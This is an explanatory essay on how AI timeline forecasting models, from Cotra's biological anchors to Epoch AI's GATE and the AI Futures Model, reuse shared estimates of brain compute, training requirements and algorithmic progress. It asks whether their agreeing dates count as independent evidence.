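# Reuse of a few published estimates as inputs across AI forecasting models

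## How AI forecasting models turn published estimates into dates

AI forecasting models are sets of equations for estimating when AI will reach a stated level of ability or, in some cases, how fast it will improve after that. Most of the widely discussed ones date from 2020 or later and come from a fairly small set of organizations: the funder Open Philanthropy, the research institute Epoch AI, and the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario. The inputs to these models are numbers or probability distributions. Modellers can seldom measure these themselves, so they take many of them from earlier publications. The same few are used repeatedly: estimates of the brain's computing power, training requirements worked out from those estimates, trend fits for chips and algorithms, and, more recently, measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

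Reuse on this scale makes it hard to tell whether similar dates from five models amount to five pieces of evidence or closer to one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used five simple models to date the "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All five dates fall between 2027 and mid-2028. But two of the models rely on self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work, and the update names a single METR report as the biggest influence on its new forecasts.

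### The calculation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a unit of computation; FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, one Nvidia H100 chip performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Because the numbers are so large, modellers work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The training requirement is the computation a modeller thinks it would take to train an AI with a given ability using a given year's algorithms. The year matters because better methods reduce the computation needed for the same performance. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which they reduce it each year. The studies that *GATE* cites found that the computation needed halves every 9 to 16 months, or falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year.

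Effective compute is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the accumulated gains from algorithmic progress, which puts hardware and methods on one scale. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software being worth ten with 2020 software. On that assumption, a 2025 run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms, and forecasters can compare that figure directly with a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms.

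The date then follows from a division:

years = log₁₀(requirement / current effective compute) / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The wait in years is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute grows each year. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the wait is 10 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. If it grows threefold a year, each year covers only 0.48 of an order of magnitude, and the wait is about 21 years.

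Setting the requirement ten times too high adds a fixed delay of one year at tenfold annual growth, or about two years at threefold. An error in the growth factor stretches or shrinks the entire wait. Suppose one modeller thinks the gap is ten orders of magnitude and another, for unrelated reasons, thinks it is six. Both take threefold annual growth from the same published trend, so they get waits of 21 years and about 12½. If growth is really tenfold, the waits should be 10 and 6 years. Both forecasts are slightly more than double what they should be, and the modellers' different estimates of the gap do not reduce this proportional error.

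### The models

Most of the later work builds on the biological anchors framework. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biological quantities, such as the brain's computing power, to derive a range of estimates for the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. According to *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to the framework, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs doubles every two years after 2025. Without the ceilings Cotra put on each trend, the three together multiply effective computation (computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) by about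 2.5 each year. At that rate, it grows by ten orders of magnitude in roughly 26 years.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) extends biological anchors. Its main output is the number of years between two levels of ability: AI able to take over a fifth of cognitive tasks without much difficulty, and AI able to take over every one. Davidson's best guess for the gap between the two was about four orders of magnitude of effective compute. At an average growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, closing that gap would take eight years. In the full model it takes about five, because AI takes over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms, which speeds up growth. In models of this sort, an error in the starting growth rate still changes the dates, but not in strict proportion.

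Epoch AI has built two of the others. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from May 2023, gets its training requirement from neural scaling laws, which are curves fitted to how a network's errors fall as the network grows and is trained on more data. Its arrival rule is another form of the formula. Transformative AI counts as achievable in the first year when the product of algorithmic gains, investment and FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. *GATE* links investment in computing to the automation of work and then to economic growth, some of which is reinvested in computing. Epoch AI describes *GATE*'s outputs as conditional forecasts that follow from the chosen settings, and warns users not to read them as its own predictions.

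The models behind *AI 2027* forecast something narrower, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when this will happen. One of their two methods starts from the date when AI systems reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds the months needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. The other extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

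The time-horizon method doesn't use FLOP, but its arithmetic is nearly the same. Lifland and Jurkovic both start from 15 minutes, METR's figure for one model at 80% reliability, and both use a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs is ten years of work, while Jurkovic's is a month and a half. Reaching those targets takes about 16 and 10 doublings, or 6.1 and 3.7 years. (Both forecasts then allow for shorter doublings and for AI speeding up its own development, which brings both medians to 2027.) With a doubling time of 7 months, which METR found over 2019–2025, the waits become 9.5 and 5.8 years. Although the targets differ eightyfold, both waits grow by the same proportion because they depend on the same doubling time.

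In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these with the AI Futures Model. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones from the "Automated Coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff, up to superintelligence. It returns to effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which the project thinks are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

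| Model | What it dates | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI becomes affordable to train | 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI that can perform all cognitive tasks | 2043 |
| Direct Approach (2023, later revised) | Transformative AI | 2029 |
| GATE (2025) | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 |
| AI 2027 models (April 2025) | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 for Lifland and Jurkovic; 2032 for FutureSearch |
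| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Automated Coder | 2029 or late 2030, depending on whose settings |

The middle column matters as much as the dates, because two models can give the same year for different milestones. A forecast of transformative AI in 2029 is very different from a forecast of automated coding in 2029.

Most of these central estimates come from Monte Carlo sampling. The modeller gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI calls each run a "rollout", and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of rollouts that have met the requirement by then. Epoch AI published probabilities of 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

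The spread of such a result reflects only the distributions used as inputs. In the Direct Approach, some of these distributions are based on trend data and others on polls of Epoch AI's own staff. One polled input is how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal statistical reasoner to tell machine writing from a person's. The middle 70% of that distribution runs from about 10 times as much text to 290 times as much. Running more rollouts makes the output distribution smoother but doesn't correct a badly centred input. If two modellers sample from the same badly centred distribution, both will get wide ranges that seem to account for the uncertainty but contain the same error.

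### Four kinds of reuse

"Using someone else's estimate" covers several practices, and an error does not pass through all of them in the same way.

The simplest form of reuse is copying a number. Davidson used the same distribution of training requirements as biological anchors, but his median was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 calculated in that report, which Cotra had rounded to 2050. The difference came from larger assumed spending and the effects of automation. Any error in the distribution affects both models in full. Because two models can share an important input and still disagree by a decade, different results don't show that their inputs are independent.

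A modeller may instead refit the data. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) ask what happens if growth in training computation slows. They fit their own model, in which time horizon depends on training computation and algorithms, to METR's series from 2019 on. Refitting can reveal a poor choice of curve but not a fault in the measurements, so if METR's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, the error affects both this model and the AI Futures Project's.

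Forecasters can also share a method but supply their own numbers. In the *AI 2027* work, FutureSearch's forecasters went through the same list of gaps as Lifland and Jurkovic and made their own estimate of each. For the step to working without outside feedback, such as ready-made tests, Jurkovic estimated 3 months of progress, Lifland 6 and FutureSearch 18. Schwarz, in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, reports an overall FutureSearch median of 2033, against 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasts add the gaps together in sequence, so they would all be less reliable if that is the wrong way to count.

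*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows how much a method can contribute by itself. The post runs figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, through Epoch AI's model. Even with the tournament's slower algorithmic progress and investment, the model gave transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the same forecasters had put the chance of that below 20%.

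The last kind, deferring to someone's judgement, is the hardest to trace because it usually leaves no citation. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is unusual in disclosing it. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the speed-up from AI in coding, measured as the excess over no speed-up, was doubling about every 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to his colleagues Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower. Published models also influence judgement. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy calls Cotra's method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking on timelines, which implies that trust in other people was also an input.

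### Separate authors and independent errors

For counting evidence, two estimates are independent when knowing the error in one would not help anyone guess the error in the other. Authorship is a poor guide to this. Cotra and Davidson wrote separate reports three years apart, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that both had underestimated yearly growth in effective compute, the bottom line of the formula. One person could also make two fairly independent estimates by using unrelated data for each. A shared input does no harm if it happens to be right, since the models then agree because they are correct.

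When forecasts agree, they are usually only partly independent. In the August 2026 update, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of dating the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, the speed-up in coding and the revenue of AI companies, "gave basically the same answer, independently". These are different kinds of data about how far AI still has to go, so the agreement is some evidence. But each method set the requirement inside the same AI Futures Model, which then used the same projection of effective compute to turn all three requirements into dates. One person also guessed the parameters for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The match made Kokotajlo only "somewhat more confident", which seems about right.

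Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Kokotajlo's model-based forecast from August, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

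## Where the brain-compute and training-requirement figures come from, and who reuses them

Forecasters were predicting when advanced AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain decades before the current forecasting models existed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post explaining the project's December 2025 forecasts, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, pioneered this method. They all started from the number of operations the brain performs each second, but they didn't all reach the same date. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Around the same time, Kurzweil and Legg both expected it in the late 2020s.

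An estimate of the brain's operations per second indicates how big a computer would be needed to run something like a brain, but not how much computation would be needed to train it. Forecasters need both, because an untrained neural network can't do anything useful. Cotra contributed a way to estimate the training requirement from the running requirement. Most of the uncertainty carried over into later models comes from that step, and rather little comes from the brain estimate.

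### The brain figure

The usual central estimate of the brain's compute is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For *GATE*, Epoch AI took this figure from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Cotra uses the same central figure and also cites Carlsmith's report.

Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any estimate of brain compute in FLOP/s has to be converted from biological quantities. Cotra quotes two of these from Carlsmith's report, the number of synapses in the brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) and the rate at which each one has a firing event (about 0.1 to 2 times a second). Multiplying the two gives 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ events per second. If each event could count as anything from one to a hundred floating-point operations, the range becomes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ near the middle on a log scale. The synapse counts and firing rates are rough measurements, but the number of operations per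 event is a judgement about which details of a cell matter for thinking.

Cotra and Epoch AI both treat the figure as uncertain, but they build their ranges around the same 10¹⁵. Cotra allows about three orders of magnitude on either side when estimating how much larger or smaller than a brain the AI would be. Epoch AI allows two orders of magnitude on either side of its brain-based estimate of the compute needed to run the AI.

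### How Cotra gets from a brain to a training run

For the anchors that carry most of the weight, Cotra's calculation is a product of three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the finished AI performs per "subjective second", a second of experience at human speed. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time the AI needs for each training data point. The last part is the number of data points, which grows with P, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network). K and α describe how fast the number of data points grows.

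Cotra sets F at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain figure, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. That judgement has some support from a short investigation by Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, which compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to be one to three orders of magnitude worse on energy use. It is hard to check whether a similar gap holds for neural networks. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), who otherwise defends biological anchors as the least bad method available, admits that the support for a steady gap between natural and artificial designs "seems very small and fragile".

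Cotra derives the parameter count, P, from F, the model's FLOP per second. Typical networks have been observed to perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra assumes that 0.1 to 10 passes a second would be enough, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four, and react in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra settles on dividing F by about 30, for a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴, a little below the number of synapses in the brain.

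Cotra estimates the number of data points from a scaling law fitted to existing networks. The law raises the number of parameters to the power α, which is about 0.8, so ten times as many parameters need about 6.3 times as many data points. Cotra has to extend the law to networks far larger than any that had been trained.

The brain estimate enters the formula twice because F also determines P. If the brain estimate is ten times too high, F is ten times too high and the number of data points is 6.3 times too high, so the training requirement is about 63 times too high. Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude in the training requirement for each order of magnitude in F.

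The choice of horizon length depends most on judgement, and Cotra names it as the largest source of uncertainty. An AI that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback after about a second. An AI might need months or years of experience for each data point if it has to learn how to pick up new skills over months, as evolution arguably taught humans to do. Cotra considers everything from one second to several years plausible and splits the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into short, medium and long, with medians of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about one year.

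One of Cotra's side calculations shows how poorly constrained the training requirement is. It assumes that training mixes short and long horizons, and that a fixed share of the remaining data goes to each horizon in turn, starting with the shortest. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but 4.4 years if it is 20%. The training requirement therefore differs by about five orders of magnitude, and nobody had a measurement that would favour one share over the other.

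For the medium horizon, an AI performing 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second uses about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 8.8 hours. Cotra's median estimate of training compute for this case is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which implies around 10¹⁴ data points, or one for every three parameters.

Cotra has six anchors in all. The other three skip parts of the formula or replace them with a different biological quantity.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
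|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32, multiplied by 1,000 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with H around 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with H around 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula, with H around one year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
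| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% goes to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low.

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra doubts that a developer could train an AI with so little compute, because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution. Cotra therefore multiplies by 1,000, again "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 10²⁷ FLOP.

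In the last step, Cotra accounts for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. Cotra reasons that if that amount or slightly more were enough, some company would already have done it, and so rules out requirements below 10²³ FLOP. Cotra also lowers the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10²⁸ FLOP. Judgement accounts for the four orders of magnitude between this median and the biological estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP.

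Cotra's evolution anchor assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm. With 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra thinks developers could improve on evolution in fairly obvious ways, such as using smaller populations, but leaves the figure unchanged, partly to make up for things the estimate omits, and calls this "an easy fudge".

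Cotra's weights are not based on data. Cotra gives an 80% probability that the long-horizon training requirement, or a smaller one, would be enough, but can see how someone else might say one in three. Anyone who copies the combined distribution also copies those weights, the horizon categories and the cutoff at the low end. The borrowed number comes mostly from one person's careful judgments about how machines learn, although a citation to "biological anchors" suggests that it came from biology.

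### What Davidson and GATE took

The Open Philanthropy report on Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gives a median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, though some summaries give 10³⁵. The lower figure probably comes from the different target in Cotra's model, which forecasts transformative AI. Davidson was forecasting AI that can do all cognitive tasks, a higher bar, and assumed that it takes ten times as much effective compute, so a median of 10³⁶ for Davidson's target corresponds to 10³⁵ for Cotra's.

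Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the training requirement with two changes. He shifted it up by one order of magnitude and cut the probability that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%. In the Monte Carlo runs, he drew every other input from his own ranges, built around conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. He also discarded runs in which AI should already have automated more of the economy than it had, but he exempted the training requirement from this check because Cotra had already made that correction. His distribution therefore includes Cotra's view of what AI companies would have tried by 2020.

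A reviewer of Davidson's draft describes the training requirement as "mostly from Cotra's bio-anchors" (*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*). The reviewer distrusts this way of comparing brains with neural networks and wouldn't be surprised if a network could match the brain with 1% as many synapses, which would have put the goal within a factor of ten of the systems then in use. Davidson kept the median requirement at 10³⁶ but also reran the model with a median of 10³¹, which moved the model's date for full automation from 2043 to about 2034.

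The training requirement that Davidson takes from Cotra affects both when advanced AI arrives and how fast takeoff is. Davidson ranks it as more important for takeoff speed than any other input. It limits the gap in effective compute between automating 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them, because that gap can't be larger than the distance from today's training runs to the full requirement. A simulation run that draws a low requirement from Cotra's distribution therefore can't have a wide gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

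In the appendix that lists *GATE*'s inputs, Epoch AI takes "a rough central estimate" of the training requirement from Cotra, about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ from Cotra's distribution. The AI Futures Project writes that *GATE* and Davidson's model both "used the same method as bio anchors" to find the requirement, but the appendix shows *GATE* reusing Cotra's results rather than the method. Any errors in those results therefore carry over more directly than they would with a shared method, since someone who repeated Cotra's steps in 2025 might have chosen a shorter horizon or different weights.

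Copying the figures may also have introduced an error. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* starts in 2025 and measures effective compute in 2025 terms, so a requirement from 2020 should be reduced to account for five years of algorithmic progress. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a rate that Epoch AI cites in the same appendix, the reduction would be a factor of 100. The entry for the training requirement doesn't mention this conversion. Part of the difference is defensible, because *GATE*'s target of automating every task is harder than Cotra's, and Davidson allowed a factor of ten for that. Even so, *GATE*'s default looks too high by Cotra's own reckoning.

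*GATE* uses the brain in two more places. The first is its estimate that the hardest tasks to automate need an AI that uses about 10²⁴ FLOP a year to run. Epoch AI gets this by taking Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over a year and adding one to two orders of magnitude for the brain's efficiency. The second is the ceiling on how much algorithms can ever improve. In one of three rough arguments for the ceiling, Epoch AI compares Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP for a human upbringing with Davidson's 10³⁶ for training an AI, and treats the gap of twelve orders of magnitude as a sign of how much algorithms might improve. Both figures trace back to the same report, because Davidson's came from Cotra. Epoch AI calls the ceiling highly speculative and sets the default far lower, at four or five orders of magnitude.

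### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its training requirement on how hard it is to tell an AI's writing from a person's, rather than on brain compute. Convergence Analysis' guide to the method, *Now THIS is forecasting*, explains it as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and guesses whether a person or an AI wrote it. The better the AI, the more text the judge needs to be 90% sure. Once the judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, Epoch AI counts the AI as good enough to do science, and therefore as transformative.

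DeepMind researchers derived the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022 by training more than 400 language models. Epoch AI uses it to estimate how much text an ideal judge would need to distinguish the writing of an AI trained with a given amount of computation from a human's. It multiplies that amount of text by a slowdown factor, its staff's polled estimate of how much more text a human judge needs. The training requirement is the amount of computation at which a human judge would need as much text as a scientific paper contains. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound, since an AI might transform science without being able to pass for a scientist, or transform society in some other way.

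The Direct Approach's estimate of the training requirement doesn't depend on synapses, lifetimes or evolution, so it wouldn't change if Carlsmith's figure were wrong by a factor of 1,000. Agreement between this separate estimate and Cotra's would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between Cotra's and Davidson's.

Cotra's and Epoch AI's approaches share some reasoning. Both rule out training requirements that past training runs have shown to be too low, though Epoch AI uses newer data. Both also require a judgment about how long a stretch of work an AI must handle to count as transformative, which Cotra expresses as the horizon length and Epoch AI as the amount of text. In the guide's experiments with Epoch AI's interactive version, the forecast was "fairly sensitive" to this threshold and to the slowdown factor, both of which are matters of opinion.

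The Direct Approach also relies on an earlier published result, DeepMind's Chinchilla law. When Epoch AI tried to replicate the law, it found inconsistencies in the data that DeepMind had presented. A summary posted under the Convergence Analysis guide reports that correcting them brings the Direct Approach's dates forward. An error in that data would have passed into any forecast that used the published law, regardless of its authors' views about the brain.

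### Whether later models descend from Cotra's

Forecasters disagree about how much the later work derives from Cotra's. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is the clearest in saying that it does. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter recalled a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo claimed to "stand on the shoulders of Ajeya Cotra", and asked whether that was right. Kokotajlo replied, "Indeed I do think of it that way." Another commenter quoted an older statement in which Kokotajlo compared the framework to a proper climate model and objected to people averaging it with other methods. In this view, everyone's timelines should be variations on Cotra's model, changed and extended where people disagree.

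That advice is reasonable for someone who wants the best single forecast, but bad for anyone who later wants to count forecasts as separate evidence, because a field that followed it would produce many dates by the same method.

Others think these models draw much less on Cotra's report. One participant in the thread told Kokotajlo that his models are "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found the allocation of credit strange. The argument for this view is that the models keep very little of the report beyond its method of estimating the training requirement, projecting effective compute, and finding when the two meet. That method works with any requirement. Davidson used both 10³¹ and 10³⁶, and the AI Futures Project now sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Even Kokotajlo, who praised the framework, thought that Cotra's distribution belonged "substantially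 to the left", meaning that much less computation would be enough.

Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of biological anchors, rejects the numbers and can't imagine how anyone could build something sound "on that foundation". Someone replying in the same thread has a more worrying complaint, that if the framework can produce 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, perhaps people pick the date first and then choose inputs to match. Another commenter defends the equation by comparing it with Drake's, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy. People get wildly different answers from Drake's equation because they disagree about the inputs, but that doesn't make the multiplication wrong.

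Both camps seem to be right, but about different models. Davidson used Cotra's number in the Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI used it in *GATE*, so the descent of those two models from Cotra's work is documented. The AI Futures Model kept the input but replaced Cotra's number. Credit for ideas is a separate question from shared error, but models can also share errors by using the same input, even with different numbers. If effective compute is a poor measure of progress, for instance because some abilities need new ideas that more computation can't supply, then every model with this input is wrong in the same direction, whatever value it uses.

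An error in the number affects fewer models, and its size depends on which part of Cotra's calculation it came from. If the brain figure is ten times too high, the three horizon-based anchors, which hold 65% of the weight, are about 63 times too high. At threefold annual growth in effective compute, that delays the forecast date by just under four years. Davidson's model and *GATE* inherit the shift, and *GATE* also overstates the compute needed to run its AIs. The Direct Approach and the AI Futures Model are unaffected. The error could also come from the horizon length. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor assumes medium horizons, and if short ones are enough, the requirement drops from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 10³¹, a difference of more than seven years at the same growth rate. Better neuroscience would not reveal this error, which the same two models also inherit.

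## Where the algorithmic-progress and hardware figures come from, and who reuses them

Forecasters need growth rates for computation and algorithms to turn a training requirement into a date. For algorithmic progress, most have relied on a few trend fits, the earliest from OpenAI and most of the others from Epoch AI.

These fits are usually indirect estimates of the rate, because algorithmic quality is hard to observe by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to the way economists estimate productivity. The analyst measures how much AI has improved, subtracts what extra computation can explain, and counts the rest as algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes anything the analyst didn't measure, such as better training data.

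### OpenAI's image-recognition figure

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, AlexNet had the right answer among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly with open-source code, and recorded how much computation each used to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. Across the six models that successively held the efficiency record, the computation needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year (2 to the power of 12/16).

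AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold, which over seven years lowers the yearly factor only from 1.7 to 1.6. The choice of task matters far more. On a translation benchmark, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, or about fourfold a year.

Cotra used the image-recognition figure as the main source on algorithmic progress for biological anchors. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, Cotra admits to having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and to having spent less time on them than on any other main component. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, a 2013 review of six domains, and relied on Christiano's summary of it, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time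 to between two and three years. Over a decade, a 16-month halving time cuts the training requirement about 180-fold, while a halving time of two and a half years cuts it 16-fold.

Cotra made the adjustment because ImageNet is a narrow task with a clear score, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving it. Nobody could do that for transformative AI, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was more likely to be too low, because it starts with AlexNet and leaves out the earlier work that made AlexNet's performance possible. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither came with data on how large the adjustment should be. Translation was at least closer to what later language models do, and the translation result pointed to faster progress.

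Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to have started from the same figure in a well-known guess about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, quotes him citing a 2020 paper by his team that put progress at about 1.68x a year, which matches a 16-month halving time. He then guessed that the rate had risen to about 4x.

### Epoch AI's fits for images and text

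For *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to existing ImageNet results instead of retraining old networks. They found a halving time of about nine months, or 2.5x a year, with a 95% interval from less than four months to more than two years. OpenAI's estimate of 16 months lies inside that interval. Part of the difference between the two estimates arises because Erdil and Besiroglu's fit also captures improvements in the software libraries that run calculations on chips, which a count of operations can miss.

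Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, extended this approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests, of which about 231 had enough information to use. The performance measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. They started from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law and added a time trend. In simplified form:

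loss = A / (N × e^(aY))^α + B / (D × e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and Y is the number of years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates a and b describe algorithmic progress, which makes a model trained in a later year perform as though it had more parameters and data than it has. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up, and the computation needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

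Their preferred version gave 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or about 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. They chose it from around 90 versions by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time predicted nearly as well, and in those versions the gain from better algorithms depends on model size. The data therefore don't clearly show whether the yearly factor is steady or varies with scale.

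Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some innovations may do little or nothing for small models. Others who used the number left out much of that caution.

Epoch AI's *GATE* takes a figure for algorithmic progress, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5x), from both the image and the text study. It uses this figure in one argument for how far algorithms could improve, which supposes that the trend could run for another four orders of magnitude. The model's own starting rate for software is lower, at 70% a year, which is a factor of 1.7 with yearly compounding or 2 with continuous compounding. The appendix names no source for that rate.

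John Crox's review of Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates took its 3x comparison figure from Epoch AI, so its correction of those older forecasts also depends on this family of fits.

### Hardware prices and training computation

The hardware figures differ less than the algorithmic ones. Cotra's assumption about falling prices implies that a dollar buys 32% more computation each year. *GATE* starts at 27.5%, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites 30% from Epoch AI. Over ten orders of magnitude of growth, these differences are small compared with the disagreement about whether algorithms improve by 1.3x or 3x a year.

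*GATE* also takes its method for estimating the upper limit on hardware from Davidson, which multiplies the most operations a chip could perform per unit of energy by the most energy a dollar could buy, then adjusts for the chip's lifetime. *GATE* uses newer numbers, including some from an Epoch AI study of chip efficiency, but any flaw in the method affects both models. Epoch AI notes that other limits might apply before either quantity reaches its maximum.

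Epoch AI's trend for training computation is used in more places. The 2024 language study took a doubling time of six months from earlier work led by Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and used it to estimate that physical computation had grown about a million-fold while algorithms improved 22,000-fold. A later update put growth at 4.1x a year, almost the same as the 4x implied by a six-month doubling time.

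*GATE* uses a slower rate, five orders of magnitude a decade, to set the point at which automation begins. Starting from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest training run at the time, a decade at that rate leads to about 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI placed the start of further automation at that level because other studies suggested that AI could automate much work within a decade. That leaves six of the roughly eleven orders of magnitude between the largest run and *GATE*'s requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, a ratio of 0.55. This ratio combines a computation trend with the training requirement from Cotra, although it looks like a separate assumption about the economy.

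### The re-estimates of 2025 and 2026

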